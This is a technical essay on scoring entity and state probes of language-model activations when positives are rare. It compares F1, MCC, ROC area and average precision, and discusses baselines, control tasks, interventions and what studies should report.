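Always answering "present" gives the highest F1 of any blind strategy. If a rule answers "present" at random for a share θ of the objects, its recall is about θ and its precision is about the prevalence π, so its F1 is about 2θπ / (θ + π). This grows with θ and is highest when θ is 1. For accuracy at low prevalence, the best blind strategy is to always answer "not present".

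In the box experiment, the local probes at the query's box number have an F1 of 0.14. The published figures suggest that this score covers all 100 objects, in which case a rule that always answers "present" would score only 0.03. If the score covered only mentioned objects, the probes would do worse than that rule.

A detector that flags almost everything can score well on F1, as happened in one published comparison. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of detecting factual errors in the reasoning steps of language models. On medical exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, a method called CoE-R caught 98% of the errors with a precision of 30%, for an F1 of 0.45. If 28% to 30% of the steps contain errors, which would fit that precision, flagging every step would score between 0.44 and 0.46. A method based on the model's uncertainty about its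 next word had an F1 of 0.32, although it ranked steps slightly better than CoE-R did (ROC area 0.54 against 0.53).

F1 also favours a different threshold from the other metrics. Suppose a probe gives one more "present" answer, which is right with probability q. In the formula 2 × hits / (number of "present" answers + number of present objects), the numerator grows by 2q on average and the denominator by 1, so the extra answer raises F1 only if q is more than half of the current F1. The cutoff is one half for accuracy and π for balanced accuracy. A probe tuned for one of these metrics will usually score lower than it could on the others.

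The threshold that gives the best F1 also changes as positives become rarer. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) found in simulations that, for a classifier of moderate quality, this threshold rose from around 0.55 to around 0.99 as prevalence fell from one in a hundred to one in a million.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the probe's answers, with both written as zeros and ones. In terms of hits (H), misses (M), false alarms (F) and correct rejections (R), it is

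MCC = (H × R − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(R + F)(R + M))

In the example this gives 63,410 / 117,731, or 0.54. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that is always wrong scores −1, and random answers score about zero. If a probe always gives the same answer, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, because one of the four sums is zero. Some programs report this as an MCC of zero.

Swapping the names of the two labels leaves MCC unchanged, but not F1. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the table. An equivalent formula shows why:

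MCC² = (recall + rejection rate − 1) × (precision + precision of "not present" − 1)

MCC is negative when both factors are negative. The left factor depends on how well the probe separates the labels, and the right factor depends on how reliable its answers are. A probe needs both factors to be high to get a high MCC. In the example, the left factor is 0.56 and the right is 0.52.

When positives are rare, almost every "not present" answer is correct, so the right-hand factor is nearly the same as precision. MCC then depends on prevalence much as precision does. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed fixed, the example's MCC of 0.54 would fall to 0.24 at a prevalence of 1.3%. MCC is also hard to translate into practical terms, whereas a precision of 57% means that 57 of 100 reported objects are in the box.

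### ROC area and average precision

ROC area and average precision measure how well a probe ranks the objects. Suppose the local probes' scores for Box 1 rank the nine mentioned objects, from highest to lowest, as peach, clock, watch, jar, pin, apple, television, brain, book. The peach, the watch and the apple are in the box.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves down this list. The area under the curve is the AUC from the previous section. It equals the share of pairs, each with one present and one absent object, in which the present object scores higher. Three present and six absent objects make 18 pairs. The peach outscores all six absent objects, the watch five and the apple three, so the area is 14/18, or 0.78. A tie counts as half, so a probe that gives every object the same score has an area of 0.5.

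A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead. Average precision, the usual estimate of the area under this curve, is the mean of the precision values at each present object in the list. Precision is 1/1 at the peach, 2/3 at the watch and 3/6 at the apple, so average precision is 0.72. A probe that gives every object the same score has an average precision equal to the prevalence, here 3/9.

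Ranking objects by scores from different probes assumes that a score of 2 means the same for the apple probe as for the peach probe. Researchers can avoid this assumption by computing a separate area under the curve for each object over many texts, then averaging the results. *KIGNet* (2025), a particle physics paper, does the same over ten kinds of particle jet.

The next table shows how the metrics change when only the prevalence varies. It uses the bell-curve probe from the previous section, whose scores average 1.8 standard deviations higher for present objects than for absent ones. For metrics that need a threshold, we use one that gives 63% recall and a 7% false-alarm rate.

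| Metric | Constant answer | 50% present | 13% present | 1.3% present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| F1 | 2π / (1 + π) if always "present" | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| MCC | undefined | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| ROC area | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average precision | π | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Subtracting the score for always answering "present" does not make F1 comparable across the columns. The same probe beats that score by 0.07 with balanced labels, 0.37 at a prevalence of 13% and 0.15 at 1.3%.

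### The dispute over rare positives

Researchers disagree about whether a ROC area that stays at 0.90 in every column is a strength or a weakness. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, see it as a weakness. In their simulations, a classifier detects 500 of 1,000 positives and raises false alarms on 16% of the negatives, which is 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000. The point on the ROC curve stays the same, but precision falls from about 76% to 24%. A reader who looks only at the ROC curve may conclude that the classifier's reports are reliable even with 10,000 negatives, when about three in four are wrong.

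They also compared two simulated classifiers that both had a ROC area of 0.8. One ranked more of the positives at the very top, which matters if someone can check only the highest-scoring cases. The precision-recall curves showed this difference.

Saito and Rehmsmeier used real worm data, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, to test five programs that look for microRNA genes. RNAmicro had the best ROC area, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but the best precision-recall area, 0.106. Giving every candidate the same score would yield a precision-recall area of 0.008. Both programs did better than that, but a biologist following up their reports would mostly have found false positives.

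*VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that the precision-recall area is more informative than the ROC area when classes are very unequal in size. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area for its own purposes because even a small false-alarm rate can fill the list of detections with errors.

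McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They start by writing the two areas in the same form:

ROC area = 1 − average of f(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of f(t) / s(t)

Here t runs over the scores of the positive cases, f(t) is the false-alarm rate with the threshold at t, and s(t) is the share of all cases that score above t. For a given dataset, the only difference that depends on the classifier is the division by s(t). Few cases score above a high threshold, so s(t) is small there, and dividing by it gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

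In the list for Box 1, the probes wrongly rank the clock just above the watch and the pin just above the apple. Swapping either pair raises the ROC area from 0.78 to 0.83. But swapping the clock and the watch raises average precision by 0.11, while swapping the pin and the apple raises it by only 0.03. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, every such correction adds the same amount to the ROC area, but corrections higher in the ranking add more to the precision-recall area.

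The choice between ROC area and precision-recall area should depend on which mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC area when nobody has specified how a classifier will be used. They also recommend it when missing a positive does serious harm, as in cancer screening, because missed positives rank low. They recommend precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive and only the top-ranked items will be examined, as when chemists select a few molecules for costly tests.

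They also found that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Selecting classifiers by precision-recall area improved the ranking mainly in the 5% group, and in a more realistic version it made the ranking worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and fit this pattern better where prevalence differed more. For entity probes, the groups would be common and rare entities. Pooled average precision might therefore rise because probes for a few frequently mentioned people improved, even while probes for everyone else got worse.

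McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that prefer the area under the precision-recall curve because of class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing to support the claim, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, also argue that the preference comes from misunderstanding how precision-recall and ROC curves differ.

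Both sides of this dispute have the mathematics right. Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument assumes that the reader wants to know how many positive reports will be right, and that the test data has the same prevalence as the data the classifier will be used on. McDermott and colleagues' argument is about comparing classifiers, and for that purpose every ROC area can look high as long as the better classifier gets the higher one. That defence weakens when events are very rare, because *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* finds that ROC area then stops distinguishing between classifiers.

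Which of two probes ranks higher can also depend on which area is used. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, their own probe had a slightly higher ROC area than a competing probe (0.739 against 0.735) but a lower precision-recall area (0.567 against 0.585). Both gaps are too small to be strong evidence that either probe is better.

### Easy negatives inflate ROC area too

In the box experiment, the choice of scored objects can matter more than the choice of area. Suppose a probe detects perfectly whether the text mentions an object but knows nothing about boxes. Assume again that ten of the 100 objects are mentioned and that 1.3 of those are in the queried box. Every present object then outscores the 90 unmentioned ones and ties with the 8.7 mentioned ones that are elsewhere. The ROC area is

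(90 + 8.7 / 2) / 98.7 = 0.96

This score looks excellent, even though the probe has no information about location. Its balanced accuracy is also 96% if it answers "present" for every mentioned object. Average precision is only 0.13 and F1 only 0.23, so these two metrics do show the problem.

The ROC area is high because most of the absent objects are easy to reject, not because present objects are rare, so this example supports Saito and Rehmsmeier less than it seems to. On the ten mentioned objects alone, the same probe has a ROC area of 0.5 and a balanced accuracy of 50%, even though present objects are still fairly rare among them. Its average precision is still 0.13, which readers can interpret only if they know the prevalence.

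### Two probe studies from 2026

*PRISM* shows how a high balanced accuracy can rest on almost no positive cases. The study trained linear probes to predict, from activations at the last input token, whether a language model was about to propose a harmful action with one of its tools. It used balanced accuracy to choose which layer to work on. The best probe for Qwen3.5-9B, mentioned earlier, had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, although its plain accuracy of 93.8% was lower than the 99.9% a constant answer would get.

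Only two of the 2,560 responses in the validation set were harmful, and the published scores imply the following counts:

| | Output "harmful" | Output "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response | 2 | 0 |
| Other response | 158 | 2,400 |

The probe makes 158 errors and the constant answer makes only two, but the constant answer gets both harmful responses wrong. The probe's precision is 2/160, or 1.25%, its F1 is 0.02 and its MCC is 0.11.

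Half of the balanced accuracy depends on those two responses. If the probe had missed one of them, the score would have been 72% instead of 97%. The Wilson interval for two detections out of two is 34% to 100%, and even that is too optimistic, because both responses came from the same family of related scenarios. *PRISM* resampled its 11 scenario families 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, and 3,491 of the samples contained no harmful response, which left balanced accuracy undefined. (The expected share is (10/11)¹¹, or 35%.) *PRISM* also warns that the choice of layer for this model has limited reliability.

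Its result for another model, Ministral-3-8B, is much more reliable because it is based on 318 harmful responses. The probe's accuracy was 83.2%, again below the 87.6% from always giving the same answer, but its balanced accuracy was 85.3%. These scores imply a recall of about 88%, a rejection rate of about 83% and a precision of about 42%. There is little doubt that the probe detects most of the harmful responses.

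*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports balanced accuracy and area under the ROC curve alongside the margin over always guessing the same answer. One of its probes predicts whether Qwen3-1.7B will refuse a question or give a confident wrong answer. Of 549 such cases, 147 were refusals. The probe detected 122 of them and mislabeled 33 confident wrong answers as refusals.

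| Metric | Probe | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.4% | 73.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.4% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| MCC | 0.74 | undefined |
| ROC area | 0.944 | 0.5 |

F1 and MCC are calculated from the published counts. All five metrics support the conclusion that the probe separates refusals from wrong answers and does not merely favour the more common label. None of them can show whether the probe responds to the model's own state or just to the wording of the question.

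The study also ran this comparison on two other models, and the margins show a weakness of their own.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Constant answer | Margin | Share of the possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 91.9% | 3.9 points | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.4% | 73.2% | 16.2 points | 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.9% | 53.6% | 30.3 points | 65% |

Accuracy and margin rank the three models in opposite orders. But the Llama probe could not have gained more than 8.1 points, because nearly all of that model's failures were refusals. The last column, calculated from the others, divides each margin by the largest margin possible, which makes the models look much more alike.

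### Which question each metric answers

Henning and colleagues note that language research has no standard metric for imbalanced data. That is reasonable, because the metrics answer different questions.

| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| How well does the probe do if present and absent objects matter equally? | Balanced accuracy |
| How closely does the set of reported objects match the set of present ones? | F1 |
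| How strongly are the probe's answers correlated with the true labels in this dataset? | MCC |
| How often does a present object score higher than an absent one? | ROC area |
| How free of false alarms is the ranking above each present object? | Average precision |

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) argues for MCC as the single standard. But MCC describes a probe at one threshold, so a low score could mean either that the threshold is badly placed or that the information is missing. The incremental probes in the box experiment have this problem, because their low precision might come partly from class weights. Their ROC area over mentioned objects would show whether they rank a box's contents above the other objects, and their average precision would show whether a stricter threshold could make their reports reliable. Neither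 metric can be calculated from a single pair of recall and precision values.

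## Which stronger baselines should an entity probe beat?

A probe can beat every constant answer without using any information about where objects are. A rule that marks every object named in the text as present in every box never misses an object, and its precision in the example is 13%.

The local probes at the final "the" have 57% precision and 63% recall, which is clearly better than guessing among the mentioned objects. Outputting "present" for a random 63% of those objects would give the same recall but only 13% precision. The probes must therefore use information about boxes as well as names.

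### Rules that use the boxes

Other rules that use only the text are much harder to beat. Kim and Schuster compared language models' written answers with a baseline that picks up to three objects at random from the clauses that name the queried box. A simpler version outputs "present" for every object in those clauses. For Box 2, those objects are the clock and the jar, and the rule is wrong only about the jar.

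A third rule counts the phrases that put an object into the box and subtracts the number that take it out. This rule is always right, because the texts never remove an object from a box that does not hold it. The next table gives the scores of all three rules on the example's seven boxes.

| Rule for answering "present" | "Present" answers | Hits | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text names the object | 63 | 8 | 100% | 13% |
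| A clause names the object and the box together | 10 | 8 | 100% | 80% |
| More phrases put the object in than take it out | 8 | 8 | 100% | 100% |

The second rule gets worse as texts get longer. Suppose a text starts with nine objects and then has four operations of each kind, each affecting one object. Its clauses link 17 object-box pairs (nine from the description, four from PUT and four from MOVE), but only nine objects are still in boxes at the end, so precision is 9/17, or 53%.

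That is close to the local probes' 57%, and the rule never misses an object. The published scores are therefore consistent with a vector that links objects to the queried box but doesn't register that some are no longer in it. CodeLlama-13B's written answers make this plausible. In texts with a single REMOVE phrase, they had a recall of 83% but a precision of 54%, and Tang and colleagues found that some of the wrong answers still included the removed object. Scoring the probes only on objects that share a clause with the queried box, such as the jar for Box 2, would show whether they distinguish the objects that stayed from those that left.

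The text always determines the right answer, so some rule will score 100%, and we can't expect a probe to beat every rule. A baseline is useful when it lacks one specific kind of information, because a probe that beats it must be getting that information from the activations.

### Beakers and text adventures

An earlier study shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained probes on the language models BART and T5 after fine-tuning the models on text from two datasets. One dataset, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The other, TextWorld, consists of transcripts of text-based games in which a player opens doors and picks up objects.

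For Alchemy, the researchers turned each possible fact into a sentence, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and ran it through the same language model to get a vector. The probe applied a linear transformation to the vectors from the beaker's initial description and chose the fact whose vector best matched the result. The TextWorld probe labelled each fact true, false or unknown.

Li and colleagues compared the probes with three baselines. "No change" predicts that everything stays as first described. "No LM" predicts each entity's most frequent final state without using a language model. The third is a probe trained on the activations of a network with random weights, which still contain some information about the input words even though the network has learned nothing about language.

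| | Alchemy, single entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, single entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| No change | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Most frequent state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

An entity counts as correct only if every fact about it is right, and a whole state only if every entity in it is correct. The whole-state score is much lower than the entity score partly because one wrong entity makes the whole state wrong. If a probe gets each of seven beakers right 75.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right 0.755⁷ = 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed whole-state score.

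Whole-state scoring is still useful because it removes the credit for unchanged entities. Predicting "no change" is correct for 62.7% of the beakers but never for all seven, since an instruction normally changes at least one.

Probes scored on precision and recall still need these baselines. For true facts in TextWorld, the probe on BART had an F1 of 0.96, but predicting the most frequent state gave 0.84, and the network with random weights gave 0.87.

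Kim and Schuster reanalysed the Alchemy result by checking which beakers the probe got right. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker's final state matched its initial state. In another 24.9%, the beaker started with liquid and ended up empty, often because of an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker", which reveals the final state without the initial one. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the initial state with later changes. The probe was right in 3.1% of these harder cases and 86.8% of the other two groups combined.

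The original error analysis supports the same conclusion. When the probe on BART was wrong about a beaker, it always gave one of two easy answers, predicting the unchanged initial state 36.8% of the time and an empty beaker the other 63.2%.

TextWorld had a different weakness. Some facts were true in every game, such as which room a chest of drawers was in, and many others nearly always had the same answer. Kim and Schuster found that predicting the most common answer from the training data was right 88.5% of the time, which makes the probe's 96.9% much less impressive. They concluded that the study gave no definitive evidence of entity tracking, but that the cause could be either the datasets or the models.

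### What the box task excludes

This reanalysis led to four requirements for the box task:

1. The states should not resemble patterns that a model is likely to have met in its original training data.
2. No single word or phrase should reveal an entity's state without the earlier text.
3. Training and test examples should share few words.
4. It should not be possible to solve the task by filling new names into a pattern from the training examples.

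Kim and Schuster assigned objects to boxes at random to meet the first requirement. To meet the second, they included no operation that simply empties a box. To meet the fourth, they recorded how many objects each box held at the start and never used the same sequence of counts in both training and test texts.

The basic task meets the second requirement only in part. "Remove the jar from Box 2" shows that the jar is gone, unless a later phrase puts it back. Kim and Schuster therefore also tested harder versions, including one with the operation "Move contents of Box 1 to Box 2". This operation does not name the objects, so a model has to work out what Box 1 held at that moment. The probes in the 2026 box experiment were trained on texts with only the three basic operations.

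### Control tasks

Baselines that use the text leave open how much of the work the probe does itself. A probe with enough adjustable weights might recognise which words are present and memorise the right label for each. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They train the same kind of probe on the same activations a second time, with arbitrary labels that the language model cannot have learned, and compare the two scores:

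selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The main example is a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 possible labels, using activations from ELMo, an older language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

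| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can also learn 93% of an arbitrary list, so its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe memorises less, though still a good deal.

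Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on the second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first-layer probes may be more accurate because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

Control labels should be as unbalanced as the real ones. Suppose 1.3% of the real labels are "present", and a researcher assigns the control labels by coin flip. A probe that always predicts the most common label scores 98.7% on the real task and about 50% on the control task. Its selectivity would be nearly 49 points, entirely because of the imbalance. If 1.3% of the control labels are "present" too, the same probe scores 98.7% on both tasks and has a selectivity of zero. Hewitt and Liang drew their control labels from the real distribution for this reason.

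Matching the balance creates another difficulty, because a perfect probe could then beat a useless one by at most 1.3 points of accuracy. When labels are rare, it makes more sense to compute selectivity from recall and precision, or from ROC area. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran control tasks for probes whose positive label applied to 17% of cases in one model and 28% in another, and scored those probes by ROC area.

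For entity probes, a control label needs a rule that also applies to new texts. A researcher could randomly label each of the 100 nouns "present" or "not present", then give every text the label of the noun it mentions first. A probe would then have to read that noun from the activations and memorise its label. Shuffling the labels among texts is easier, but the labels then follow no rule, so a probe trained on them will score at chance on the test set however much it can memorise. Shuffling is therefore mainly a check for errors in the evaluation.

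*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this kind. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The ideal solution is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unseen words, which is unlike any real language task. The objection matters here because whether an entity is in a box depends on context even more than word class does. High selectivity would show that an entity probe did not succeed by memorising words, but the probe could still be following the clause rule described earlier.

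### Absent, omitted and distorted entities

How well a probe seems to work also depends on what it has to distinguish. In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024) studied models that turn a list of facts about people and places into English sentences. The output sometimes leaves out an entity from the input (an omission) or gets its name or number partly wrong (a distortion). The researchers tried to predict these mistakes from the vectors that BART computes for the input, before it writes anything.

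Their probe takes two inputs, the average of those vectors and a vector for one entity, and predicts whether the output will name that entity correctly. As an upper bound, they trained a similar probe to distinguish entities that the output names from entities that are not in the input. F1 here treats the omitted, distorted or absent entities as the positive class.

| Entities to separate from correctly named ones | F1, one layer | F1, two layers |
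|---|---|---|
| Absent from the input | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Omitted from the output | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Distorted in the output | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The first row resembles the task of a mention probe, and both networks do it well. In the other two rows every entity is in the input, so detecting its name does not help. A study that mixed absent entities with omitted ones could report a high score that came mostly from the absent ones.

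F1 again needs care in this study, because two control probes had different F1 scores even though neither could tell the classes apart. The probe trained on shuffled labels had an F1 of 0.00 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is what a probe scores if it never predicts an omission. With random weights in BART's encoder, the average F1 for omissions was 0.31 and the balanced accuracy 0.49. This second control had a higher F1 because it predicted omissions more often, so 0.31 is the fairer baseline for the real probe's F1 of 0.69.

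Faille and colleagues also tested whether the probe merely recognised entities that BART tends to omit. They restricted the test to entities that BART mentions in some outputs and omits in others. Balanced accuracy was 0.74, slightly below the 0.77 for all entities, so the identity of the entity alone does not explain the probe's accuracy.

The two-layer probe compares less favourably with a classifier that used 12 simple features of the data, such as an entity's position and how often it occurs. When omissions and distortions counted as one class of mistake, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.76, against 0.82 for the probe. It reached only 0.37 for omissions alone and 0.59 for distortions alone. The test sets were not identical, but the model's activations seem to add much more for omissions than for the combined class.

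Easy negatives can also affect which direction researchers extract from a model's activations. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction that marks correct answers. A direction computed by comparing correct answers with no answer picked the right option on a four-option science test 27.6% of the time for Gemma-2-2B, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A direction computed by comparing correct answers with wrong ones was right 66.5% of the time. The first direction mainly captured whether there was any answer. An apple probe runs a similar risk if nearly all its negative training texts contain no apple.

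### A baseline without the order of events

Tracking changes often requires knowing about earlier events. An August 2026 test isolated this requirement by having a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read transcripts of simulated login sessions it took no part in. In these sessions, three failed logins lock the account, and logging out resets the count. The transcripts never state which of six conditions the session is in, such as "logged in" or "locked", so a reader has to infer it from the events.

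A linear probe identified the condition 88.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common condition would have been right 20% of the time. But a classifier that saw only the words of the transcript reached 76.9%, so most of the probe's apparent success was possible without the model.

The more informative comparison uses only the cases where order matters. For example, a login followed by a logout leaves the session in a different state from a logout followed by a login. A method that uses only the number of times each event occurred can do no better than pick the most common outcome for each combination of counts, which scores 60.4% on these cases. The probe scored 80.8%, so the activations must contain information about order.

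The test also included a control task whose arbitrary labels depended only on the wording. This control showed that the high scores in early layers came partly from memorised phrases, so the main analysis used layer 18, even though layer 4 had the highest accuracy.

Even there, the probe could not tell two failed logins from a locked account, choosing correctly between them in 50.8% of the order-dependent cases. Two probes trained on separate halves of the data agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe got wrong. If the activations had encoded a wrong count, both probes should usually have given the same wrong answer, so the errors look more like guesses.

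The same baseline would be useless for the basic box task. The counting rule in the first table doesn't use the order of the phrases, and it is always right. A model can solve Tang and colleagues' version by adding up the phrases about each object and box, although they describe entity tracking as "a fundamentally sequential task". Order would matter in the version that moves the contents of a box without naming them, since the result depends on what the box held at the time.

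### Does the model use what the probe finds?

None of these baselines can show whether the information affects the model's answers, so researchers also change the activations and observe the output.

Li and colleagues did this in Alchemy. They ran the model on two texts, one with an instruction that drained the first beaker and one with an instruction that drained the second. They then replaced the second beaker's vectors in the first text with those from the second text, and had the model write the next instruction. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

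The model clearly uses something in those vectors, but Kim and Schuster point out that the transplanted beaker was always one that an instruction had just drained. The vectors may have carried only information about the word "drain", not a full description of the beaker's state. Like a probe, an intervention can therefore mislead if a simpler cue in its examples could explain the result.

The remove-tag experiment separates decoding from use more sharply. The remove-tag probes are accurate both at the object's name and at the box number, and more so at the box number. Tang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the tag by erasing it. For a single probe direction w of length one, erasing means subtracting the part of the vector h that lies along it:

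h′ = h − (w · h) w

The probe's weighted sum is then zero for every text, so its output no longer depends on the vector. Because the remove-tag probe has three outputs with separate weights, the researchers removed all the directions spanned by those weights. They intervened on one layer at a time and, for each operation, used 100 texts that the model had originally answered correctly.

If the model relies on the tag, erasing it after "Remove the jar from Box 2" should make the jar reappear in the answer, while the clock stays. Erasing it at the word "jar" in the early layers had this effect, but erasing it at the box number, where the probe reads it best, did not bring the removed object back. Changing several layers at once, reversing the tag, and strengthening the opposite tag also failed. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

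A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model might hold the same information in a form that the probe's directions miss. But for PUT, erasure at the box number made the model leave out the newly added object, so the method can change the model's answers at that position.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model marks the object as removed, regardless of which box the text removed it from. This causes no errors in the ordinary box texts, because each object is in only one place. They therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where it should cause errors, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out.

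| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach and later puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best single layer restored the object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations. In the third, it restored the object in only 24% of failures for CodeLlama-13B and 50% for Llama-3.1-70B, probably because the model also has to determine which operation came last.

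An intervention can also work well where a probe does poorly. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied vectors from a run in which a model reasoned step by step into a run in which it had to answer at once, and trained probes to predict which vectors would produce the right answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about causes, the probe's ROC area was 0.52, hardly better than chance. Yet turning the model's vector towards a direction built from the successful vectors for each question raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. This shows that activations can strongly affect an answer even when a linear probe trained across questions can barely predict their effect. It does not show that the model would find these directions unaided, because building them required knowing the correct answers.

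## What should a study of entity probes report?

Medical researchers have a similar problem with diagnostic tests, because most people tested for a rare disease do not have it. They have a checklist for reporting such studies, which Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) updated in *STARD 2015*. As *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains, its 30 items include the cut-off for a positive result and confidence intervals for the estimates. A checklist for entity probes can be shorter. A study should report:

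1. The scored set and its prevalence, because the same precision can be excellent over all 100 objects and no better than guessing over the mentioned ones.
2. The numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, because readers can calculate accuracy, recall, precision and F1 from them.
3. Recall and precision for the label "present", because accuracy can stay high while a probe misses most of the objects in a box.
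4. The score of the best constant answer on the same set, because an accuracy of 89% means little to a reader who doesn't know that always answering "not present" scores about 87%.
5. How the researchers chose the threshold and on which texts, because a threshold tuned on the test texts flatters the probe.
6. The class weights used in training, because they can make a probe answer "present" on weak evidence.
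7. Whether recall and precision pool all decisions or average over objects, because an average gives a rare object as much weight as a common one.
8. Intervals from resampling whole texts, because decisions about the same text can share errors.

The four counts take one line to print, but researchers often leave them out. They are also on the medical checklist, but *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found them in fewer than 20% of 114 articles on diagnostic accuracy in a radiology journal. For *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, reviewers tried to reconstruct missing counts from other published figures, but many studies reported too few. In the box experiment, the counts would have shown at once which objects the published precision covers.

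Studies often omit intervals as well. For *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) searched a psychology database for articles that used language models and reported precision and recall or F1. Fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

The effect of resampling whole groups depends on the data. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked language models by the research ideas they proposed, using 200 sets of background literature with six comparisons each. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. Miller recommends printing the number of groups beside the number of items, which for the box experiment would be about 700 texts and about 5,000 prompts.

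Researchers can also work out in advance how many texts they need. Anglin calculates that measuring a recall of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 245 cases in which an object is present. With 1.3 present objects per text, about 190 texts would be enough for pooled recall. Measuring the apple probe's recall to within the same margin would take almost 19,000 texts, because the apple is in the queried box in only 1.3% of them.

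### Matching metrics to claims

The right scored set depends on what a study claims. The baselines in this table assume texts with seven boxes and ten mentioned objects.

| Claim | What to report | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| "The model registers which objects were mentioned" | Recall and precision of the mention probes over all 100 objects | Always answering "mentioned", with a precision of 10% |
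| "It knows what is in this box" | Recall and precision of the local probes over mentioned objects | Reporting every object that shares a clause with the box |
| "It holds the state of every box" | Share of the objects outside the queried box that the global probes place correctly | Always naming one other box, which is right about 17% of the time |
| "This probe can serve as a detector" | Recall, precision and false alarms per text at a fixed threshold, over everything the detector will have to judge | The simplest existing tool for the same job |

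If a study claims that a probe detects whether a text mentions an object, the scored set should include unmentioned objects, because the probe can't produce a false positive without them. If the claim is that the probe detects which box an object is in, the study should leave unmentioned objects out or report them separately, because a probe can reject a hat that the text never names without any information about the boxes.

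For the third claim, a study should exclude the queried box from the score, because a global probe could place the objects in that box correctly using information about that box alone. A high share of correct locations does not show that the whole record is right, so the study should also report the share of texts in which the probes place every object correctly.

A detector has to work on the texts its users will give it, so a study should calculate precision for the prevalence expected there.

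### A complete report on invented counts

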